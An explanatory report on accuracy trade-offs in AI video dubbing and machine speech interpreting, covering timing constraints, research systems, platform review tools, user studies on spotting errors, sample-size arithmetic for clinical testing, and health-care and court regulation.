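In a dubbed video, the new voice has to start, pause and stop roughly when the original speaker does, which researchers call isochrony. In close-ups, it should also seem to come from the speaker's lips. Someone who interprets for a nurse can usually take an extra second or two to finish a sentence, but in a dubbed video the next sentence or shot may have started by then. Even a translator with weeks to work on the script therefore has reasons to leave things out.

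### An instruction that grows by a quarter

Suppose the narrator of a training video takes six seconds to say, "Do not open the valve until the pump has stopped and the gauge reads zero." A full German translation, "Öffnen Sie das Ventil erst, wenn die Pumpe stillsteht und das Manometer null anzeigt," has 22 syllables to the English 18 and takes 7.5 seconds to say at a natural pace.

| Choice | Result | What the viewer may lose |
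|---|---|---|
| Speak faster | The voice speeds up by 25% and every word fits | The slow pace that marked the sentence as a warning |
| Shorten | The translator removes a fifth of the speaking time | Some politeness, or a whole condition |
| Overrun | The voice continues for 1.5 seconds into the next shot | The match between words and picture |
| Cut off at six seconds | The voice stops partway through "Manometer" | The condition about the gauge |

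A translation can be shortened without losing safety information. "Ventil erst öffnen, wenn Pumpe steht und Manometer null zeigt" has the clipped style of a printed manual but keeps both conditions for opening the valve, that the pump has stopped and the gauge reads zero. "Öffnen Sie das Ventil erst, wenn das Manometer null anzeigt" sounds more natural but leaves out the pump, so someone might open the valve while the pump is running. Both versions have 16 syllables, so a check of length alone won't catch the omission.

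A 1.5-second overrun doesn't delay the next sentence if the narrator then pauses for two seconds. Without pauses, eight such overruns would leave the voice 12 seconds behind the picture. A company that owns the footage can avoid the delay by holding the frame for another 1.5 seconds each time.

Cutting the voice off is the worst choice, especially in German. "Do not open the valve" becomes "Öffnen Sie das Ventil nicht", which without its last word means "Open the valve."

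### What professional dubbers give up

In *Dubbing in Practice*, Brannon, Virkar and Thompson (2022) studied how professionals handle this conflict. They started with 319.57 hours of television from 54 Amazon shows, all recorded in English, and matched lines with their German or Spanish dubs to get 42,850 pairs.

The dubbers often didn't match the original actors' timing. Brannon and colleagues divided the time when both actors were speaking by the time when at least one was, which gives 1 for perfect timing. The average was 0.66, and only slightly higher (0.68) when the speaker's mouth was visible. Even then, the two actors' mouths would have had the same visible shape only about 12% of the time.

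The dubbers were less willing to rush. Their pace varied less than the original actors' pace, whereas speeding up and slowing down to fit the slots would probably have made it vary more. Two automatic quality scores were no lower for lines spoken on screen, where the pressure to fit is greatest, than for lines spoken off screen. Brannon and colleagues conclude that dubbers don't seem to sacrifice translation quality to meet the other constraints.

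The evidence on translation quality is the weakest part of the study. Nobody read the translations to judge them, and fewer than a tenth of the pairs were labeled for whether the speaker was on screen. The comparison would also miss any loss of quality that affected on-screen and off-screen lines equally. The researchers matched lines mainly by content and discarded pairs whose midpoints were more than a second apart, which may have excluded the loosest dubs. They cite an earlier study by Karakanta and colleagues that found worse translations when the speaker was on screen.

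A newer analysis of professional dubs, *Is Prosody Lost in Translation?* (2026), found correlations of 0.88 to 0.89 between the durations of original and dubbed lines, and suggests that actors don't need to change their pace drastically. But a high correlation can't show that the dubbed lines fit the original timing, because the correlation would be perfect even if every dubbed line ran 25% longer than the original.

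### How software fits speech into the slot

An early approach was to keep the translated text within 10% of the source's length in characters. Professional dubbers don't follow this limit. In the Amazon shows, about 70% of lines differed in length from the source by more than 10%, and the ratio of text lengths explained less than 8% of the variation in how well the dubbed speech overlapped with the original.

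Later systems estimate how long the translated speech will last. *Length Aware Speech Translation for Video Dubbing* (2025) describes a model that generates several translations of different lengths, estimates the duration of each without producing audio, and selects the closest fit, subject to rules meant to protect quality. According to the paper, forcing a translation into the time remaining often produces unnatural phrasing.

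Developers can also train the translator to prefer lines that fit. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Video Dubbing Duration Alignment with Segment Supervised Preference Optimization*, use this penalty for a source line s and its translation t:

penalty = e^max(0, Dur(t) − Dur(s)) + max(0, Dur(s) − Dur(t)) − 1

Dur is the duration of the line when a synthetic voice reads it. With durations in seconds, the full German instruction is 1.5 seconds too long and gets a penalty of 3.48. The version without the pump would last about 5.5 seconds and get a penalty of only 0.5. Cui and colleagues also score translation quality, which should count against the missing condition, but the timing formula alone gives the dangerous version a lower penalty.

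*PS-TTS* (Hong, Song and colleagues, 2026) rewords a translation until its estimated duration is within about a third of a second of the target. It accepts a rewording only if it scores at least 0.75 for similarity in meaning to the source. Such scores often change little when a number changes, so this threshold may not catch a changed dose or pressure limit.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *X-Dubbing*, measured how different ways of fitting dubbed speech to the original affect accuracy. Their system detects when the speaker talks and pauses. A translation model then writes a script with pause markers, and a voice model speaks it in exactly the original duration, guided by the pauses and the speaker's mouth. To train the translation model, they had it write several versions of each line, voiced them, and scored them for pace, lip movements and predicted translation quality. They trained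 it to favor one version over another only if it scored better on at least one measure and no worse on the others, so a better lip match could not make up for a worse quality score.

The system was tested on French TEDx talks dubbed into English. BLEU here compares a transcript of the dubbed audio with a reference translation, so it also reflects errors in the dubbed voice. Pause overlap is 1 if the pauses match perfectly.

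| Method | BLEU | Pause overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cascade | 41.93 | 0.129 |
| Translate each stretch between pauses separately | 38.61 | 0.578 |
| Choose among eight translations | 41.35 | 0.149 |
| Choose among eight paraphrases | 26.81 | 0.139 |
| X-Dubbing | 42.34 | 0.551 |

Translating each stretch separately matches the pauses well but lowers the BLEU score by about three points, probably because the program can't use the rest of the sentence. Paraphrasing lowers it by 15 points. Some of that drop reflects only a change of wording, which BLEU penalises even when the meaning is preserved. But the selection gave lip movements four times the weight of predicted quality, so some meaning may well have been lost too.

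X-Dubbing matched the pauses with no loss of BLEU, so good timing doesn't have to make a translation less accurate. But the test used short clips with one speaker, and French into English is probably easier than English into German, where the text tends to grow. The 15 people who rated the dubs judged timing and naturalness but not meaning. Choi and colleagues also compared the audio with the script for a version of the system without the final round of training, and found that about 14% of words were wrong, missing or in the wrong stretch of speech. Some of those errors came from the speech recogniser used for the check, but a reviewer who reads only the script would miss the errors that were in the audio.

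Timing scores can't reveal a missing condition either. A common timing score, which Koudounas and colleagues also use, is the share of lines whose length is within 20% or 40% of the original. The full German instruction passes only at 40%, while the version without the pump passes at both thresholds.

### Terms, formulas and things on the screen

TEDx speakers address a general audience, whereas a conference talk may contain a technical term in every sentence. Researchers often test on ACL 60/60, a set of ten recorded presentations from a 2022 computational linguistics conference, about two hours in total. Papi and colleagues included it when they compared systems. They counted how many names and technical terms were translated correctly, and compared results on whole talks with results on single sentences. Because all ten talks come from one field, results on this set don't show how well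 a system would translate a talk on surgery or welding.

Technical words need their own score because they make up a small share of a talk, so errors in them barely change the overall error rate. *Do Slides Help?* (2025) divides the number of technical words that a recogniser got wrong or missed by the number the speaker used. Suppose a 1,000-word talk contains 40 technical words, and the recogniser's only errors are getting ten of them wrong. The ordinary word error rate is 1%, while the rate for technical words is 25%. The measure doesn't count technical words that the recogniser adds but the speaker never said.

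Many speech translation test sets don't mark terminology. *Locate-and-Focus* (2025) used a language model to extract pairs of terms from existing English–Chinese and English–German data, then checked them by hand. A company could do the same with its own manuals.

A list of expected terms can help a system translate, but it can also lead the system to insert a term that nobody said. *When to Use Extra Context* (2026) describes a system that builds its list from the title and abstract of the speaker's paper. The system treats the list as unreliable and uses a listed term only when the audio supports it.

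The meaning of a spoken formula can depend on where the speaker pauses. "One over x, plus two" means 1/x + 2, but "one over, x plus two" means 1/(x + 2). If x is 2, the first equals 2.5 and the second equals 0.25. A dub that moves the pause changes the formula, although viewers can check the formula if it is on a slide.

Units in a dub have to match what is on screen. If the narrator says "keep it below 30 psi" and the dub converts this to 2 bar, a viewer who sees the needle at 25 may think the pressure is far too high. Court interpreter exams require candidates to leave measures unconverted, and that is the safer rule here too. The same applies to menu labels. If the software shows a button marked "Discard" and the dub gives only the Spanish word, viewers will look for a button that isn't there.

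Pointing words such as "this one" are harder to translate because the soundtrack doesn't identify what they refer to. "Turn this one off" becomes "Apague este" in Spanish if the narrator means the motor (*el motor*) and "Apague esta" if he means the pump (*la bomba*). If both machines are in view, the wrong ending directs the viewer to the wrong machine. Even a correct translation can mislead if it runs too long and the picture changes before it finishes.

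### What the platforms dub and what creators can check

YouTube dubs on the largest scale. According to YouTube's *Unlocking a global audience with auto dubbing*, its auto dubbing feature covers 27 languages, and an average of more than 6 million people a day watched at least ten minutes of dubbed content in December 2025. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining auto dubbing* that the feature formally launched in 2024 on channels focused on knowledge and information, so instructional videos were among the first it dubbed.

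Dubbing is on by default for eligible YouTube creators, according to Google's *Use automatic dubbing*. YouTube doesn't dub videos over two hours long or speech so fast that the dub would be unlistenable. The page also warns that the system may have trouble with proper nouns, idioms and jargon, which are common in technical talks.

Creators can choose to approve each dub before it appears. They can preview it, read its transcript, and publish, withdraw or delete it, but they can't edit it. In May, YouTube (2026) said it was building tools to let creators adjust dubs. Until those tools are available, a creator who finds one wrong number in a Hindi dub has to delete the dub, leave the mistake in or upload their own version. Most creators can't read Hindi, and the help page describes no accuracy score or warning about doubtful passages.

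Google may also regenerate dubs over time to improve their quality, so viewers may hear a version that the creator never checked. Live dubbing leaves even less room for review, and Qureshi (2026) reports in *Made On YouTube 2026 Event Unveils Major AI Upgrades* that YouTube is adding it to live broadcasts.

Creators on Facebook and Instagram have to turn on translation for a reel. Meta (2025) offers dubbing that imitates the creator's voice, with the option to alter their lip movements, and announced in July 2026 that it was expanding to 14 languages on Instagram. Creators can review a translation before it appears, and 9to5Mac (2025) reports that they can also flag errors. Both companies let viewers choose the original audio and label dubbed videos as machine-translated, but the labels don't identify which sentences are wrong.

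### Reviewing a dubbed technical video

A company that publishes safety or training videos needs a stricter check than a preview. The procedure below applies the interpreters' rule against omission, addition and distortion, and adds checks for timing and picture.

1. Before dubbing, have someone who knows the subject correct the source transcript. They should mark every term, number, unit, formula, negation and condition, and every reference to the screen, with its time in the video.
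2. Make a transcript from the dubbed audio, and have a person correct it by ear. The script may contain words that the voice skipped.
3. Have a bilingual reviewer who knows the equipment compare the two transcripts, starting with the marked items. Automatic checks on numbers and terms can help, but shouldn't replace the reviewer.
4. For each line, divide the time that a full translation would need by the time available. Reread the lines with the highest ratios, because the system had most reason to cut those. The valve instruction has a ratio of 1.25.
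5. Watch the dub with the picture. Each instruction should arrive while the viewer can see what it refers to, and spoken labels, units and formulas should agree with the screen.
6. Ask someone who knows only the target language to watch the video and explain when it is safe to open the valve. This can expose a sentence that is accurate on paper but too fast to follow.
7. Correct the faults and watch the new version in full. Don't publish while any critical error remains. On a platform that may regenerate its dubs, upload the approved audio track instead.

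A dub may still depart from the source in ways that would be wrong in court interpreting. It can drop "um", false starts and "as I said before" to leave time for a condition the speaker stated. It can shorten "this red button that you can see here on the left" to "the red button on the left". It can reorder a sentence so that viewers hear the key word when they see the matching picture, or read out a translation of an English warning sign that they can't read. The speaker or owner of a recorded video can also approve each change before anyone hears it, which is rarely possible in live interpreting.

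Dubbers have more freedom with fiction than with technical talks. Brannon and colleagues cite an example from the dubbing scholar Frederic Chaume, in which an omelette that viewers can't see becomes a pie because the word fits the actor's lips better. This change does no harm in a comedy but would distort the meaning of a cookery lesson.

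## Catching errors in use and deciding where a system may serve

A company can have a bilingual reviewer check a dubbed video before anyone watches it. In a clinic, the patient hears the translation seconds after the nurse speaks, so someone has to notice any errors during the conversation. People who know only one of the two languages are bad at noticing them, and although some aids help, none tested so far makes these people reliable.

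### What users notice

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. Each visitor read four short Spanish messages with English translations, two of them faulty, and picked the photo that matched each message. Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every kind of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not a change of meaning, such as "Pisé letras" ("I stepped on letters") becoming "Write letters". Visitors with no Spanish did not rate any kind of faulty translation significantly lower than the correct ones. They missed even "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase", although other English speakers had noticed such faults in a pilot test. Only 63 visitors had no Spanish, so the study could have missed a weak ability to spot errors. Xiao and colleagues conclude that such users often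 rely on a translation because they cannot assess it, not because they believe it.

Practice doesn't necessarily help either. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 45 people listen to French sentences and read machine translations of them. Participants chose which sentences to send to a professional translator, and a program then tried to answer a question from the resulting text. Wrong answers and unnecessary requests lost them points. Over 16 passages, people with intermediate or fluent French got better at picking the faulty sentences. The 13 people with only basic French did not, and tended to send more sentences to the translator instead. A nurse who speaks no Spanish is even less equipped to spot faulty translations from Spanish.

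Some participants also saw the system's French transcript. It seemed to help intermediate speakers, who averaged 56.7 with it and 30.0 without it, but fluent speakers scored lower with it (54.2 against 71.0). These groups had only five or six people each, so the differences may not be real. Others saw suspected errors highlighted in the English. The program then answered 70.0% of questions correctly instead of 64.6%, but the average score fell from 46.9 to 38.5 because people often requested a new translation of anything highlighted. The highlights came from xCOMET, which had the correct English for comparison. A live system would not have the correct English, so its highlights would probably be worse.

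### Which aids help

An older study, *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023), tested two aids on 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians decided whether they would give a patient Google's Chinese translation of each of 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions. They first decided without help. Then 35 saw a back-translation, and 30 saw a label estimating whether the translation was consistent with the source, kept most of its meaning, or kept only some. Three bilingual physicians had judged 13 of the translations inadequate, and nine of the 28 carried at least a moderate clinical risk.

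The table shows how many physicians in each group made the right decision on the seven sentences for which Mehandru and colleagues give figures.

| Subject of the sentence | Risk from the translation | Right with back-translation | Right with quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy and three drugs for it | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
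| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| The cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Not drinking or driving on a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoiding ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The labels failed because the model rated the risky translations too highly. It labelled two of the nine as consistent and five as keeping most of the meaning.

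Yet the labels did better on the study's main measure, which rewards physicians for confidence when they are right and penalises it when they are wrong. That score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the labels, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation. Physicians with labels were better at accepting good translations, while those with back-translation were better at rejecting bad ones. Back-translation may therefore have made physicians more suspicious of all translations, as well as better at spotting errors. Physicians had less confidence in back-translation than in the labels, although they caught more of the harmful errors with it. Google's translations and quality estimation have both changed since 2023, so these percentages are out of date, but a hospital still has to choose between accepting more bad translations and rejecting more good ones.

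In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) compared four aids for judging translations. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether the Spanish translations of 20 sentences about COVID-19 were safe to share with a neighbour. Half of the translations were not safe. Participants decided correctly 76.5% of the time with a table of questions and answers made by the AskQE method, 71.6% with a back-translation, 69.3% with a language model's written explanation and 64.7% with errors highlighted in the Spanish text, which they couldn't read.

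Participants rated the written explanations as helpful as the question table and the back-translation. But the explanations turned a correct decision into a wrong one in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7.8% and 7.2% for the other two. Staff satisfaction with an aid is therefore weak evidence that it works.

The exact ranking is uncertain because the published standard errors match a calculation that treats about 360 decisions per group as independent, although only about 18 people made them. The translation errors were also planted, which usually makes them easier to find. Even so, people with the best aid got nearly one decision in four wrong, and they were worse at recognising bad translations than good ones.

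Participants in both experiments had time to read each sentence carefully, which a nurse can do only for the few sentences that matter most. She can also ask the patient to repeat the instruction, as many clinicians already do to check understanding. If she said "fifteen" but the patient heard *cincuenta* (fifty), he will repeat *cincuenta*, and the system should return "fifty" in English. *Quince* (fifteen) and *cincuenta* sound very different, so a second recognition error is unlikely to hide the first. Repeating the instruction also catches a number that went wrong in the synthetic voice, which a back-translation of the text would miss. It is less good at exposing an omission, because the nurse has to notice that the patient never mentioned stopping the medicine.

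### The cost of false alarms

A system could also warn users automatically. Suppose it mistranslates 5% of the 200 utterances in a visit, or 10 of them. A detector that correctly classifies 90% of the faulty translations and 90% of the 190 correct ones catches nine errors, misses one and raises 19 false alarms. The nurse gets 28 warnings, about one for every seven utterances, and about two-thirds of them are wrong.

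The other rows change one or two of these assumptions. Fractions are averages over many visits.

| Faulty utterances | Detector right on faulty ones | Detector right on correct ones | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 90% | 9 | 1 | 19 | 32% |
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 19.8 | 8% |
| 5% | 90% | 99% | 9 | 1 | 1.9 | 83% |
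| 5% | 50% | 99% | 5 | 5 | 1.9 | 72% |

In the second row, the translation is better but the warnings are less reliable. A nurse who has seen eleven false warnings will probably ignore the twelfth, even though it is correct. The last row describes a cautious detector. People would take its warnings seriously, but it misses half the errors.

User experiments can hide this problem because so many of the translations they use contain errors. Nearly half the translations shown to the physicians were inadequate. Mehandru and colleagues cite an earlier study of discharge instructions in which inaccurate translations by Google risked clinically significant harm in 8% of Chinese sentences and 2% of Spanish ones. At those rates, an aid that makes physicians suspicious of every translation would delay many good ones for each bad one it stopped.

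One remedy is to warn only about utterances where an error could do serious harm. If 20 of the 200 contain a dose, an allergy, a negation or a condition, and one of those is faulty, the original detector raises about two false alarms and has a 90% chance of catching the error. A nurse could reasonably stop for every alarm. The other 180 utterances would get no warnings, so someone has to choose these categories carefully.

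### Asking, correcting and admitting doubt

Professional codes require interpreters to ask about anything unclear, correct their own mistakes and report conditions that prevent good work. Sperber and colleagues describe how a conference interpreter's response escalates. If a minor detail is unclear, the interpreter generalises. If the content is important, the interpreter asks the speaker or, where that is impossible, admits the failure. If failures become frequent, for instance because of bad sound, the interpreter warns the audience or even refuses to continue.

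Current systems do very little of this. Sperber and colleagues write that these systems can take few actions, such as detecting when someone starts and stops speaking. Researchers know how to estimate a model's confidence and have trained language models to answer "unknown", but they have seldom applied these methods to speech translation. Sperber and colleagues think the hardest part may be deciding when to use each response. False alarms make that decision hard, because a system that asked for a repeat 28 times in a visit would be unusable. Human interpreters need to ask only a few times because they know which unclear words matter, such as a dose, and can let a muffled "anyway" pass.

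Unlike a human interpreter, a system with a screen can mark a doubtful word or make a sound without interrupting anyone. It could also use the screen to show corrections. Sperber and colleagues note that a good conference interpreter silently corrects an obvious slip, such as "million" for "billion", and they ask whether users would want a machine to do the same, or only if it showed the change. Interpreters in American courts must leave a speaker's mistakes uncorrected, so a machine interpreting there should too.

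Sperber and colleagues reviewed published research and did not test products, and newer systems may behave better. A buyer can check by playing a system 40 spoken instructions, 20 of them with a loud noise over the dose, and counting how often it asks for a repeat in each half. A system that asks 18 times in the noisy half and once in the quiet half is behaving as an interpreter would. A system that supplies a number in the noisy half fails, even if it guesses correctly.

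Testing self-correction requires a different recording. A nurse might say, "Your cousin called. She'll drive you home." Spanish has different words for a male cousin (*primo*) and a female one (*prima*), so a system that translates the first sentence immediately may choose the wrong one. When it reaches "she", it should correct itself aloud. If it doesn't, the patient may think two people are involved.

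### What a supervising interpreter adds

Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, argues that AI should only supplement professional interpreters, and that interpreters and trained clinicians should supervise it. A supervisor who knows both languages can compare the source with the translation and ask the patient what an unfamiliar expression means. In Lopez Vera's invented example, a patient uses an idiom for chest tightness and the software translates it as "discomfort" instead of "pressure", so the doctor doesn't investigate. An alarm that flags odd wording would not catch this error.

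But an interpreter who listens to the whole visit costs about as much as one who interprets it. A hospital saves money only if one supervisor covers several rooms and responds to alarms. With 28 alarms in a half-hour visit and 20 seconds to check each, one room takes up more than nine minutes of the supervisor's time. Three rooms would keep the supervisor busy almost constantly, and some alarms would have to wait. The supervisor would also miss errors that raised no alarm. A supervisor who listens continuously may miss errors too, because people who monitor a mostly reliable machine tend to lose concentration.

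Checking the translation afterwards is cheaper. An interpreter could listen to the recording of the nurse's instruction that afternoon and, if it was mistranslated, phone the patient before the first night-time dose. This works whenever there is still time to correct the error, but it is useless for consent to an operation that has already taken place.

### How many clean tests are enough

A hospital first has to decide whether to use the system at all. It needs one limit on overall accuracy and another on critical errors, because a system can score well on average and still reverse a negation. Checking the second limit requires a much larger test than most buyers would expect.

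Suppose testers check n separate segments, such as single utterances, and find no critical error. If the true rate of critical errors were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To say with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, that chance has to be 5% or less, which gives:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 1%, n is 299. The table also shows how many segments the testers need if they find one critical error.

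| Rate to rule out | Segments needed with no critical error | Segments needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A small test is weak evidence of a low error rate, for human interpreters as well as machines. In the comparison by Feinberg and colleagues, the Spanish interpreter made no clinical errors in 14 passages. By the same formula, this shows only that the interpreter's clinical error rate was below about 19% of passages.

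Even 300 clean segments may not be enough. In a visit of 200 utterances, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly two critical errors per visit. To keep the average below one error per ten visits, the rate has to be below 0.05%, and showing that takes about 6,000 clean utterances. Few hospitals could mark that many in every language. They could instead test only the kinds of utterance in which a critical error is likely. If a visit has 20 of these, the limit rises to 0.5%, and about 600 clean utterances are enough. This assumes the other 180 are harmless.

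The formula also assumes that the segments are independent, which they rarely are. A system that misunderstands one speaker's accent will probably do so again a minute later. If each recording supplies m segments and r is the correlation between their errors, the test is worth only about this many independent segments:

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If a test uses ten recordings of 30 segments each, and segments from the same recording have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 segments provide only as much information as about 77 independent ones. Finding no errors would then rule out error rates above roughly 4%, whereas 300 independent segments would rule out rates above 1%. Testers should therefore sample many speakers and take only a few segments from each.

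A hospital that fails any system with a critical error in 300 independent segments will still misjudge some systems. A system with a true critical-error rate of 0.5% per segment has a 22% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of failing. A pass applies only to the language, direction and software version tested, so the hospital needs to repeat at least part of the test after a major update.

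### The rules in health care and the courts

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by health care providers that receive federal money. Two parts of its regulation bear on AI (eCFR). Providers must offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs interpreting. If they use machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source documents contain complex, non-literal or technical language.

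The review rule may not cover speech, because it refers to text and documents. In a letter explaining the rules to providers, the US health department, HHS, describes machine translation as "automated translation that is text based", according to Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements*. A lawyer could argue that this description fits a cascade, which translates text in its middle step, but the same argument would hardly work for an end-to-end model. It would be strange if a patient's protection depended on that difference. Mondaq's *AI in healthcare translation and interpretive services* takes the review rule to cover interpreting too, but finds that the framework as a whole neither clearly includes nor clearly excludes AI.

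Even if the review rule didn't apply to speech, a hospital would still have to offer a qualified interpreter. According to Mondaq, a qualified interpreter must have shown proficiency in both languages and must follow accepted interpreting ethics, including confidentiality. Software that never flags uncertain translations seems unlikely to qualify. The safest reading is that a hospital may use an app while an interpreter is on the way, but can't use it to avoid offering one.

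If the review rule does cover speech, its timing is awkward, because a translator can review a leaflet before the patient sees it but a spoken instruction only after the patient has heard it. In its letter, HHS asks for review "as soon as practicable", according to McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*. HHS also addresses a similar problem, in which interpreting goes ahead without a qualified interpreter because none is immediately available. Slator reports that a qualified interpreter should later confirm or supplement what was said. A hospital that saved its recordings could have an AI system's interpreting checked in the same way.

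Providers can also break the law without meaning to, because both Section 1557 and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act cover unintentional discrimination, including giving some people a different service from others (National Health Law Program, 2024). Google's app did much worse in Burmese in the test by Feinberg and colleagues, so a hospital that tested an app in Spanish and then used it for Burmese could face a discrimination complaint.

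American courts have less guidance. The model code for court interpreters sets duties for people, and the Kansas ruling on Google Translate concerned a roadside search, so neither establishes whether software may interpret testimony. A courthouse could still adapt the Kansas court's distinction between simple questions and consent to a search by allowing an app at the information desk but not for testimony.

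Ireland's Courts Service spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting, and is considering AI translators to save money (Murphy, 2026, *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money*). St James's Hospital, the country's largest acute hospital, is also looking for translation technology, according to Echo Live's *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*. Its essential requirements are ease of use, good translation in a medical context and compliance with GDPR, the European data protection law. The hospital wants the technology for urgent needs and for short appointments in which patients answer quick questions about their medical history. But even a quick question, such as whether a patient is allergic to penicillin, can be dangerous to mistranslate.

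Buyers can also get guidance from the SAFE AI Task Force, a group of organisations from the interpreting industry, and CoSET, a coalition for sign language equity. MultiLingual's *SAFE AI Task Force and CoSET Release "AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit"* describes the first part of their toolkit. Its five checklists cover an organisation's readiness, the setting, the level of risk, the vendor and the request for proposals. Buyers score each use by risk and decide when to pass a conversation to a human interpreter. The model contract wording includes a compulsory pilot and human backup. The toolkit has no legal force. The first part can help a hospital organise its decision, but it doesn't set a pass mark because performance metrics are left to a second part.

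### Strict limits or no interpreter

Lopez Vera argues that AI use should be strictly limited because routine use would make a lower standard of care seem normal for patients who don't speak English well. The software works worst in languages with little training data, so the patients with the fewest alternatives would get the worst service. Many products also send speech to outside servers, and patients may not know this. Lopez Vera leaves aside whether AI is better than no interpreting, but accepts that it may help when no professional is available.

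That situation is common. Imperial College London's *AI to improve hospital discharge communication* describes research by Ricky Odedra in a children's emergency department in London. Odedra found that staff discharged families without professional interpreters, even when there was a language barrier. Families often received advice about medicines and follow-up care in English or through unchecked informal translation, and a ban on AI would not have given them an interpreter.

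Some invented figures make the disagreement easier to see. Suppose a serious misunderstanding occurs in 5% of discharges with an interpreter, 20% with an app and 50% in English only. The table shows how many misunderstandings would occur per 100 patients.

| Policy | Interpreters reach 40 of 100 patients | Interpreters reach 90 of 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| No app | 32 | 9.5 |
| App only where no interpreter is available | 14 | 6.5 |
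| App for everyone | 20 | 20 |

The middle policy is best in both hospitals, and Lopez Vera could accept it in principle. The dispute is over whether a hospital that buys an app for the patients without interpreters will keep paying for interpreters for the others. If it stops, the first hospital is still better off than with no app, but the second has doubled its misunderstandings. The Irish Courts Service's interest in saving money suggests that it is reasonable to worry about this. The first hospital could also have hired more interpreters, which would reduce misunderstandings more than any policy in the table.

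Real figures would have to come from pilots, but early reports of these mostly describe plans. *Translation tech for patients trialled in Northern Ireland* (Digital Health, 2024) covers a handheld translator that the Southern Health and Social Care Trust had delivered to at least 20 GP practices. The article calls the device helpful, but it appeared about a month into a pilot due to run until March 2025, too early to establish how accurate the device was. *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a current Australian trial at Monash Health, where 45% of patients speak a language other than English at home. Monash Health is testing a tool in its hospitals and clinics that will initially cover ten languages. It is developing and evaluating the tool with the vendor, Heidi, so it has some influence over the design, but the vendor is helping to judge its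 own product.

A pilot could settle more of the dispute if bilingual checkers who don't work for the vendor marked a random sample of its recordings in each language. Staff would also need to record what they would have done without the system, since replacing a telephone interpreter is very different from replacing gestures. The hospital should also publish its interpreter hours from before and during the pilot. If those hours fall while the number of patients who need interpreting stays the same, the system is replacing interpreters as well as helping patients who would otherwise have had none.
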